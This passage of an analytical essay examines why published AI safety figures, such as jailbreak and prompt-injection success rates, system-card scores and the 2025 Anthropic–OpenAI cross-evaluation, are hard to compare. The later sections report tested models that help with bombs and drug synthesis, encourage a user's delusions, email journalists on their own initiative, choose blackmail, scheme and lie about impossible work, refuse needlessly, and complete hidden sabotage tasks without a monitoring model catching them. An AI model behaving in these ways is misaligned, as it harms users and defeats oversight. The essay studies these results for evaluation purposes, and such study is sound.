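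$$R_N \approx 1 - (1 - R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is small when many goals have almost no chance of success per try, and the success rate then rises slowly with more tries. For example, if attackers reach 60% of goals within 100 tries, the formula predicts that they will reach 78% within 1,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and 87% when it is 0.5.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict attack success rates at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, though their introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same result. They warn that the estimated parameters apply only to the attacker, model, judge and set of goals used in the estimate.

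Overall rates aren't enough for this kind of prediction. A Beta distribution that matches the first two Opus 4.5 figures gives about 85% after 100 tries, far above the published 63%. If another lab published only a single-try rate of 4.7%, its 100-try rate could be anything from 4.7% to about 99%, for the same reason that Lab A's 3% didn't determine its 50-try rate. So a reader can't convert one lab's single-try figure into a 100-try figure to compare with another lab's.

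The reader also can't assume that the single-try ranking would hold with more tries. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are practically tied at one try and about 4 points apart at 100. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are 1 point apart at one try and 13 at 100. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower single-try rate had overtaken the other by the 15th try. Two models could swap places in the same way.

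Comparing success rates measured with different numbers of tries can wrongly reverse the ranking of two models. Attackers succeed 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with ten tries, and 12.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro with one. Comparing these figures would suggest that Opus 4.5 is nearly three times as vulnerable, although it has the lower rate at every number of tries in the chart.

### Sampling error

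Chance can also produce a difference between two rates that estimate comparable quantities. Suppose two labs each run 300 prompts, one try each, and their models fail 9 and 15 of them, or 3% and 5%. The usual 95% interval for the difference is:

$$(0.05 - 0.03) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{300} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{300}}$$

The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so the second model's attack success rate could be anywhere from one point lower to five points higher than the first's. The labs would need about 1,500 prompts each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 3% and 5%.

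They would need fewer prompts if they ran the same ones on both models and kept the individual results. Suppose the first model's 9 failures are all among the 15 prompts that the second model failed. The models then differ on only 6 prompts, all in the first model's favor, and the interval narrows to roughly 0.4 to 3.6 points. If the two models failed entirely different prompts, the interval would hardly change. The percentages are 3% and 5% in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt to know which interval applies.

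More attempts at the same scenarios don't make up for having few scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker made 8,000 attempts on each model across only 40 scenarios. With thinking on, it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 7 against Claude Sonnet 5. If we treat the scenarios as representative of coding tasks in general and the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points.

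A confidence interval accounts only for chance. A lab could run 300,000 prompts and get a tiny margin of error even if it compared the success rate when an attacker gets one try with the rate when an attacker gets 392.

### When a large gap is informative

A reasonable objection is that some gaps are too large for such faults to explain. If one model fails 3% of the time and another 60%, surely the first is safer, even if the tests differed slightly.

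The 89% and 31% from Llama 2 are a counterexample, since the difference in counting could account for the whole gap. The choice of judge can also produce large gaps. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that ran one attack on two Claude models and scored the replies with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The first judge's results make Sonnet look more vulnerable and the second's make Haiku look more vulnerable, and either gap would look decisive to someone who saw only that judge's results. The selection effect can also make two equally safe models look ten times apart.

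VentureBeat listed 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 5% for OpenAI's o1 and 89% for GPT-5 in a table row labeled as a single-attempt coding rate. The 89% came from other companies' tests of GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it. The row doesn't establish that GPT-5 was about 19 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, or that o1 and Opus 4.5 were about equally vulnerable. VentureBeat itself warns that such figures are hard to compare directly.

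But the objection is right about some cases. In the medical example, suppose the three-year survival rate on the new treatment was higher than the two-year rate on the standard one. The mismatch puts the new treatment at a disadvantage, because its two-year rate must be at least as high as its three-year rate. The new treatment therefore has the higher two-year survival rate.

In Anthropic's results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on a single try. Sol's rate can only go up with more tries, and at 15 it was 20.0%. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards, but it tested Sol through OpenAI's public service, which may have had some. If so, they probably lowered Sol's rate. The difference in tries and any difference in safeguards both favor Sol, so they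 can't explain why it did worse.

Some doubts remain because Anthropic helped create the benchmark, and because Gray Swan's partners kept attacks that worked across several models, which could favor a model with unusual weaknesses. The benchmark also has so few scenarios that a single one that attackers broke 56% of the time would be enough to produce Opus 5's 2.0%. Anthropic says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't directly comparable, because attackers had practised on that model when the attacks were collected.

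A second test of Sol gives a rough idea of how much the choice of attacks matters. OpenAI reported a 15-try rate of 27.0% for Sol on a different set of Gray Swan attacks, 7 points higher than Anthropic's figure. That difference is smaller than the 18-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol in Anthropic's results, so those results are decent evidence that Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sol in scenarios like these. They are weaker evidence that it was ten times better, as Anthropic's 15-try figures suggest. The ratio also depends on the number of tries. It is about 15 on a single try, and with enough tries both rates could approach 100% and the ratio could fall to 1.

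When the direction of a fault is unknown, one can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain the gap between two rates. If the models with measured rates of 3% and 60% both truly failed 3% of the time, the judge must have wrongly flagged about 59% of the second model's acceptable replies. Only about 1 in 20 of that model's flagged replies would then be a real failure, which someone could test in an afternoon by reading 20 of them. For measured rates of 3% and 5%, a false positive rate of about 2% would be enough to explain the gap, and ruling that out would take far more work.

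### What permits a comparison

The most reliable comparison uses the same attack goals, conditions, attempt limit and success criterion for both models. The conditions include the tools, the system prompt, the safeguards and the attacker's knowledge and resources. It also requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and correcting for them if they differ much.

Two labs' attack success rates can also be compared when the labs use different goals, if both draw their goals at random from the same population. This is hard because the labs would first have to agree on the population, such as requests that fraudsters make, and then find a way to sample from it.

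Different budgets are less of a problem if the lab with the larger one has kept its results for each goal. Suppose Lab A allowed 100 tries per goal and Lab B allowed 10. If $c$ of Lab A's $n$ tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those tries includes at least one success is:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If Lab A achieved a goal on 5 of its 100 tries, its chance of achieving that goal within 10 tries is about 42%. Averaging this chance over all its goals gives Lab A a 10-try rate to compare with Lab B's, provided the other conditions match. If Lab A's attacker learned as it went, its later tries were better, so the lab should use the first 10 tries instead.

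This calculation is easy but requires the right records. Chouldechova and colleagues had hoped to reanalyze other researchers' logged results, but the logs lacked the necessary detail, so they had to rerun the experiments.

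## What the labs' safety reports let a reader compare

Most readers have a lab's system cards but not its results for each goal. The cards are long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages, according to VentureBeat. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents for 28 models into trading cards, lists GPT-6 Astra's system card at 28,000 words. To compare two labs, a reader has to find the details of matching tests in both labs' system cards.

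OpenAI and Anthropic both report tests involving harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside content. The table shows one test of each kind from each company's 2026 documents.

| Test | Attacks | What the score counts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, OpenAI (GPT-5.6) | Production Benchmarks, size not disclosed | Responses that OpenAI's policies don't disallow | Off |
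| Harmful requests, Anthropic (Opus 5.5) | 61 malicious requests to a coding agent | Requests refused | Off |
| Jailbreaks, OpenAI (GPT-5.6) | Multi-turn attacks from internal red teaming | How far responses help someone do harm | Off |
| Jailbreaks, Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | Attempts to get past the finished model's protections | Severity of the worst jailbreak found | On |
| Hidden instructions, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | Success within 15 tries | On |
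| Hidden instructions, Anthropic (Opus 5) | 28 scenarios from Gray Swan | Success within 15 tries | Off |

None of the three pairs matches. The two companies' measures differ most on jailbreaks. OpenAI scores the replies of a model without added safeguards, while Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Both results could be true of the same model, since 10% of jailbreaks could work on it without any of them being critical. Anthropic ran the standard safety tests in that card on Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, so the scores describe a version that most customers can't get.

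The pair on harmful requests is missing more information. The Production Benchmarks section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores to three decimal places but not the size of the prompt set, the number of replies per prompt, a margin of error or a description of the graders. The prompts are also private.

A reader can estimate the size of some test sets from the published scores. OpenAI reports seven models' scores for gore, meaning graphic or gratuitously bloody content: 0.800, 0.877, 0.831, 0.800, 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585. The smallest set that could produce all seven scores has 65 conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.708, for example, is 46 out of 65. The extremism scores fit a set of 53 in the same way. Larger sets, such as 130 for gore, would also fit, but the true sizes are probably small.

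If the gore set has 65 conversations, the drop from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for Sol comes from 6 of them. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 5 points better to 24 points worse, assuming the two results are independent. The drop to 0.585 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, comes from 14 conversations and is too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI describes the whole GPT-5.6 series as similar to earlier models except on gore. The exception for gore is fair for Luna but uncertain for Sol, and a reader needs the size of the set to tell.

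Anthropic gave a margin of ±0.29 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.76%, quoted earlier. If that is a 95% interval, it implies about 5,600 independent responses. Anthropic's figure may therefore come from a set nearly a hundred times as large as one of the other lab's categories, which a reader couldn't guess from the scores.

### An attempt to rank the models

Readers can't reliably rank the labs on how their models handle harmful requests, because the scores depend on which prompts each lab used. Both labs report something close to a share of acceptable replies, but OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so its scores should be lower than those from a set of ordinary violating requests.

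Hidden instructions are a more promising basis for comparison, but not if each lab's own tests are the only evidence. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. VentureBeat reports that, with the model's thinking mode on, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single section on the subject, with a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. These results can't be used to rank the two models, even if a reader subtracts the robustness score from 100% to get an attack success rate, because OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors and Anthropic tested new attacks on a browser.

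By the summer, Anthropic was testing rivals' models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, and OpenAI was also using Gray Swan's attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results, which are listed here with OpenAI's own figures for Astra and Sol.

| Model | Attack success within 15 tries | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
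| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Sol appears twice because both companies tested it, and OpenAI's attacks broke it more often. On OpenAI's attacks, Astra's rate is 31% of Sol's (8.5 divided by 27.0). If that ratio held on Anthropic's benchmark, Astra's rate there would be about 6.3%. Astra would still be in fifth place, but practically level with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

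The ranking fails because the adjustment assumes that both sets of attacks favor Astra over Sol to the same degree, and the selection effect gives good reason to doubt that. A reader could check the assumption with a list of the scenarios and each model's result on each one. The choice of attacks could also explain why Astra scored worse than Opus 5. The difference in safeguards can't explain that, since Astra had them on and they probably helped it.

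Even the models that Anthropic tested together are hard to rank. With 28 scenarios, each one is worth 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Muse Spark and Sol or between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be ranked at all because attackers had practised on it. Opus 5 still did much better than Muse Spark and Sol, but on a benchmark that its own developer helped create.

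### Following one lab over time

Within a single card, a lab's scores for its successive models are usually easier to compare, since the same company runs the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table covers seven models, from GPT-5.1 to the three GPT-5.6 models, with fresh results for the older ones. The extremism score fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5, then rose to 0.962 for Sol. If the set has 53 conversations, those scores correspond to 0, 4 and 2 failures.

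Linking scores across two of OpenAI's cards is harder. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one test and renamed "violence" as "gore", so a reader continuing the old violence series has to use the gore scores. The "violent illicit behavior" category, despite its similar name, is about helping people commit violent acts.

The sections of the system cards have also changed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, has a section called "Disallowed Content Evaluations". By September 2026, OpenAI was putting its tests of challenging prompts under "Safe Completions" and reporting fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks separately. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has an entry for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for the fixed set. A reader trying to follow Astra's 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks into the next release would apparently find no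 matching section.

A newer OpenAI method could provide a steadier series. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, replaces the model's last reply with one from the new model, and has a program label the result. OpenAI used this method to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would violate its harassment policy. Sol failed 1.8% of the merged hate and harassment test in the Production Benchmarks, a rate about 200 times as high, although the categories don't match exactly.

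The two methods can also give opposite results about whether a model has improved. On sexual content, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the Production Benchmarks (0.948 against 0.944), but the simulation predicted a 40% rise in violations, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The rise was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, though the test used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once. The simulation is probably a better guide to ordinary use, while the benchmarks are probably a better guide to difficult cases.

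But the simulation series already has a break, because OpenAI changed its procedure so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts against what later happened.

A lab may also change a model in response to its test results. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI then saw jailbreak resistance get worse in its next two models and adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, ten weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. To compare jailbreak resistance across these models, a reader needs to know whether each score comes from before or after the adjustment.

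Anthropic's series has similar breaks. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark, and only its single-try figures allow the same number of tries on both benchmarks. Those figures were 4.7% for Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark, then 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5 on the newer one. Only the last two are comparable, because the benchmarks use different attacks. OpenAI's single-try figures were also much lower on the newer benchmark (3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 12.6% for GPT-5.1 on the older one). Both companies may have improved their models, or the newer attacks may be easier to resist on one try.

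Anthropic's automated attacker, which gets 200 tries at each scenario, seems to provide a longer series of results. VentureBeat reports that the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic later tested Opus 5 on 14 computer-use scenarios too, and the attacker succeeded in only one when thinking was on. If the scenarios stayed the same, that is a large improvement in less than six months.

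The coding results show the opposite. Attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 but succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5. Opus 5 may be far easier to hijack while coding, even though it is far harder to hijack while using a computer. Alternatively, Anthropic may have changed the scenarios, or the attacker may have become better at coding attacks. Running the new test on Opus 4.6 would show which explanation is right.

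The browser results are also easy to misread. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, but it is describing Anthropic's own software, which may have had safeguards on. If it did, the result should be compared with Opus 4.8's 0.5%, or with the zero Opus 4.8 achieved with safeguards on and thinking off, rather than with Opus 4.8's 31.5%. Zero out of 129 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in such scenarios.

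Anthropic added harder versions of its tests of harmful and harmless requests between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it kept the standard versions too, so the series of results stayed intact. When it introduced multi-turn election tests with Opus 5, it also ran them on Opus 4.8, so that series started with two models.

A lab's ratings can change for reasons that have little to do with test scores. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader comparing the two ratings might conclude that Mythos 5.1 had done worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic didn't report that.

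### Filling the gaps with estimates

Researchers who want to compare more labs have to decide how to handle missing figures. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and tried to describe ten models on seven indicators using only public evidence. They marked 13 of the 70 values as estimates. Five of the ten models come from the largest American developers, and these five models' scores for resisting attacks are below. A score of 1 means that no attack succeeded.

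| Model | One try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 (reported) | 0.37 (reported) |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 (reported) | 0.40 (estimated) |
| Gemini 3 | 0.94 (reported) | 0.35 (estimated) |
| Llama 4 | 0.84 (reported) | 0.52 (estimated) |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 (estimated) | 0.22 (estimated) |

The labels in this table come from the study's second list, which gives the source of each value. On that list, 27 values are estimates, compared with 13 values marked beside the scores. For the 100-try rate, 8 of 10 values are estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban say the two sets of labels mean different things, but a reader who relied on the marks would think the 100-try figures for GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 had all been measured.

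The study's top two models at 100 tries, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, rank ahead of every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but both of their scores are estimates. The estimate for Gemini 3 looks badly wrong. Its score of 0.35 means that attackers succeed 65% of the time, about as often as against Opus 4.5, but the rate for Gemini 3 Pro in Anthropic's November 2025 chart was 92.0%. The study's Opus 4.5 value matches that chart, so a measured figure for Gemini 3 Pro was available on what seems to be the same benchmark.

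Ulurmak and Kurban don't present the table as a ranking, and they warn against extrapolating from single-try results. Their main conclusion is that researchers should report capability, resistance to attack and openness separately. The Gemini example supports them, since a blank cell would have been more informative than the estimate.

### Disclosure and the quality of testing

Other studies measure how much developers disclose. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) first read the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. The five leading developers also emphasized different topics. For example, xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack for Grok 4.1, while Meta discussed Llama 4's environmental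 footprint.

They then gave each of 50 models a score out of 100. For each topic, a program searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the developer had covered the topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behavior, which is worth 4 points per model. Together they lost 148 of the 200 points available, or 74%.

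These scores give little information about red teaming. Jailbreaks, adversarial robustness, refusals and red-teaming results are together worth 8 of the 100 points, so a developer could disclose nothing about all four and still score 92. The scoring also rewards detailed documentation regardless of how thorough the testing was. A lab that carefully documents 50 blunt requests, each sent once, earns the same mark for jailbreaks as a lab that documents a year of expert attacks. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years on one chip. That is some evidence of serious testing, but a completeness score does not count it.

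Measures of openness can also give different results for the same company. xAI is among the leaders in Mamirov and colleagues' study, but Ulurmak and Kurban gave Grok 4 only 0.33 out of 1 for transparency, half of what they gave the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Neither study is enough to conclude much about xAI, because they cover different versions of Grok and use different criteria, and Ulurmak and Kurban mark their Grok score as an estimate.

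Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has been running for longer. Mamirov and colleagues note that its 2024 edition used information supplied by developers, which gives more depth but requires their cooperation. Ulurmak and Kurban report that the industry's average score fell in the 2025 edition, with large differences between companies. Developers may have become more secretive. But if the index also changed its questions, its scores are not directly comparable between editions, just as a lab's results are not directly comparable after it revises its test set.

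Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclose less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information. The study searched for safety-related keywords, so a card could count even if it contained only a general warning that the model may produce harmful text. Chae and colleagues found many such warnings, with no description of the test procedure, the failures observed or the attacks that caused them. How much a card covered was almost unrelated to the model's popularity and much more closely related to who developed it.

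The term "system card" can mislead readers because companies use it for different kinds of document. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the reports that large companies publish but doesn't score them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards contain safety tests of new models, while most of Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. Someone who counted system cards would therefore put Meta well ahead. The paper proposes a standard format that also lists known hazards and fixes, one of several such proposals.

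A lab can look worse because it discloses more. Anthropic published Opus 4.8's browser results both with safeguards (0.5%) and without them (31.5%), and VentureBeat's headline figure was the 31.5%. If Anthropic had published only the 0.5%, it would have had a better headline, but its system card would have been less informative. OpenAI published a score against known attacks on connectors, which gave reporters no comparable number for a headline.

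## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

System cards are hard to compare because each lab mostly runs its own tests on its own models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal tests on each other's models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each released a report on August 27. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar title.

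Anthropic and OpenAI tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab tested the other's models and reported the results alongside those for its own. Reasoning is always on in o3 and o4-mini, absent from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and optional for users of the two Claude models.

All six models are now out of date. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, and by December 2026 it was selling the GPT-6 family, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. We can learn little about current models from the exercise, but it remains the best example of two labs running their private tests on the same set of models.

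Both labs tested each other's models through the public *API*, which lets outside developers send requests to a model from their own software. They therefore didn't test ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters. Each company relaxed some filters on its own API that would have interfered with the tests. Neither had to hand over its test set, although its prompts passed through the other company's servers.

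Neither company could run all of its tests on the other's models. Anthropic's tools didn't work with the API for o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, so Anthropic didn't test that model. It also couldn't use any test that requires reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI dropped its tests of *developer messages*, a level of instruction that its own models recognize but Claude doesn't.

### Anthropic's automated auditor

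Anthropic wanted to know what harmful actions a model might attempt if given the chance, without estimating how often such chances arise. Its main test used an auditing agent built on a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The agent played the user, wrote the system prompt and simulated the environment, including any tool output. It worked from 250 *seed prompts*, short instructions that each describe a situation to explore.

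The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns (16 by the auditor) and 250 conversations of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also judged the conversations. It didn't see which model it was grading, except in the rare cases where the model named itself.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bombs and terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally cautious. All the models except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to get help, then began encouraging the delusions a few turns later. This was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

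The auditor also gave the models chances to expose wrongdoing by the organisations they worked for. Every model occasionally did so without being told to, for example by emailing journalists. Opus 4 did it most often, by a modest margin.

Bowman and colleagues call their 250 seeds "fairly arbitrary" and warn that the absolute scores mean nothing, but they think clear differences between models usually reflect differences a person would notice in the transcripts. On needless refusal, for example, o3 scored high in about 4% of transcripts and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. Suppose each rate comes from 1,250 conversations and Sonnet 4's is exactly 1%. If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points. If the five or so conversations from each seed always turn out the same, each model has only 250 independent results, and the interval widens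 to between 0.3 and 5.7 points. The gap is probably real either way, but its size is uncertain.

The seeds also left the auditor to fill in much of each scenario. In later work on a seed-driven auditor, Anthropic found that vague seeds often led the auditor to invent unrealistic details, and staff rewrote many of the seeds with more background. An auditor that invents details may also put two models in quite different situations from the same seed.

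A second Anthropic agent reached a different result on o3. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, had no seeds, and looked for worrying behavior. It investigated each model 50 times, taking about 100 turns and half an hour each time, and mostly found ways to get help with misuse. OpenAI's models were again somewhat more willing to help, but o3 did no better than the Claude models. The second agent made many short attempts and revised them when they failed, while the first held long conversations in elaborate settings. o3 may have been less resistant to the second agent's approach, but the agents differed in too many other ways to be sure.

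The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. Bowman and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that o3 and o4-mini were aligned "as well or better" overall.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI ran tests in four areas: conflicts between instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors (often called *hallucinations*) and scheming. It usually tested Claude with reasoning on.

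| Test | Main result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Obeying the system prompt when the user objects | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 | OpenAI's testers had found the conversations by attacking particular models |
| Jailbreaks from a set called StrongREJECT | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude | The automated grader made more mistakes on Claude |
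| Acting as a math tutor who won't give away answers | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did very well | OpenAI left out developer messages, which help its models |
| Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%, while o3 answered far more and made more errors | OpenAI's models may depend more on web access |
| Scheming in 13 simulated tasks | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall | OpenAI had developed almost all the tasks against its own smaller models |

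On the factual tests, a model could give fewer wrong answers by declining more questions. Suppose two models are each right on half the questions they answer, but one declines 70 of 100 questions and the other answers them all. The first gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while the second gives 50 of each. On one of its two factual tests, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so much of the difference in errors came from how often each model answered.

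To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. A task might tempt the model to claim it had finished impossible work. OpenAI ran each of the 13 tasks 100 times and checked whether the model misbehaved or lied about it afterwards. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without, and o4-mini did about as badly.

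An average scheming rate over 13 tasks doesn't show how the scheming is spread among them. A model that always schemes in one task and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in every task. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks in which each model never schemed, schemed less than 5% of the time, or schemed less than half the time. It found that reasoning models sometimes identified the tasks as tests. If one model does this more often than another and behaves better as a result, its lower scheming rate may not carry over to real use.

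### Why shared tests didn't produce comparable scores

Running the same tests on every model was a real improvement on comparing two system cards. But both labs said they weren't attempting precise comparisons, and the details of their tests support that caution.

The clearest problem is where the attacks came from. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's human red-teamers had developed each series of messages against a particular OpenAI model. OpenAI then replayed the messages unchanged on Claude, and expected Claude to do well for that reason. This selection effect alone could produce a lead about as large as Claude's narrow lead over o3.

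Anthropic had the same problem in reverse, because it had built a set of fictional scenarios, including one about blackmail, around Claude's known weaknesses. GPT-4.1 behaved about as badly in them as Anthropic's Sonnet models, so it might look worse in scenarios built around its own weaknesses. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini. In the modified versions, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues say those rates aren't directly comparable with the other models' and recommend treating the scenarios as proof that the behavior exists.

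The near-tie on scheming is harder to interpret because OpenAI had developed the tasks using earlier models such as o3-mini. If o3 and o4-mini shared those models' weaknesses, the tasks put them at a disadvantage, and they might beat Claude on a neutral set. If OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses, the tasks favored o3 and o4-mini.

"Claude Opus 4" also refers to different configurations in the two reports. Anthropic ran it without extended reasoning, while OpenAI usually turned reasoning on. The setting made a large difference in the tutoring test, where Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. A reader therefore can't treat Anthropic's misuse score and OpenAI's jailbreak score for Opus 4 as a profile of one system. Anthropic also compared o3, which always reasons, with Claude models that weren't reasoning, and this may explain part of o3's good results.

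#### Tools and instructions

Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. In the main audit, the software wrote tool calls into the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn. Such an error can make a model look safer, because a harmful action never happens, or less honest, because the model claims to have done something it didn't do. Bowman and colleagues don't think the errors changed their results on misuse or sycophancy much. They published no scores from the audit for deception or self-preservation, because the auditor often failed to set up those complicated scenarios properly and the judge had trouble following what happened.

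The software mattered more in SHADE-Arena, an Anthropic test in which an agent must complete both an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to problems like this. So they also divided each model's success rate on the harmful tasks by its rate on the ordinary ones. If one model completes 60% of ordinary tasks and 12% of harmful ones, and another completes 30% and 6%, both have a ratio of 0.2, and the first may simply be better at using the software. On this measure, o4-mini was more effective at sabotage than expected and o3 was less effective.

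Testing every model under identical conditions can also be unfair. OpenAI put the tutoring instructions in the system message for all the models, because Claude has no developer message. When OpenAI used a developer message for its own models, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Customers who want the best protection from those models would use a developer message. The test under equal conditions is therefore a less reliable guide to how a tutoring product built on GPT-4.1 would behave, but testing each model at its best would have meant comparing different set-ups.

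#### The judges

OpenAI's StrongREJECT test used about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions, or roughly 1,200 prompts. The main score covered only the tenth of attempts that an automated grader rated most harmful. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of Claude's small deficit came from grading errors. With those errors taken into account, Claude was about level with o3.

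One question was how a landlord could disguise discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 declined and then listed lawful ways to choose tenants, and the grader counted this as resistance. Opus 4 gave much the same lawful advice without first declining, and the grader counted it as a failure.

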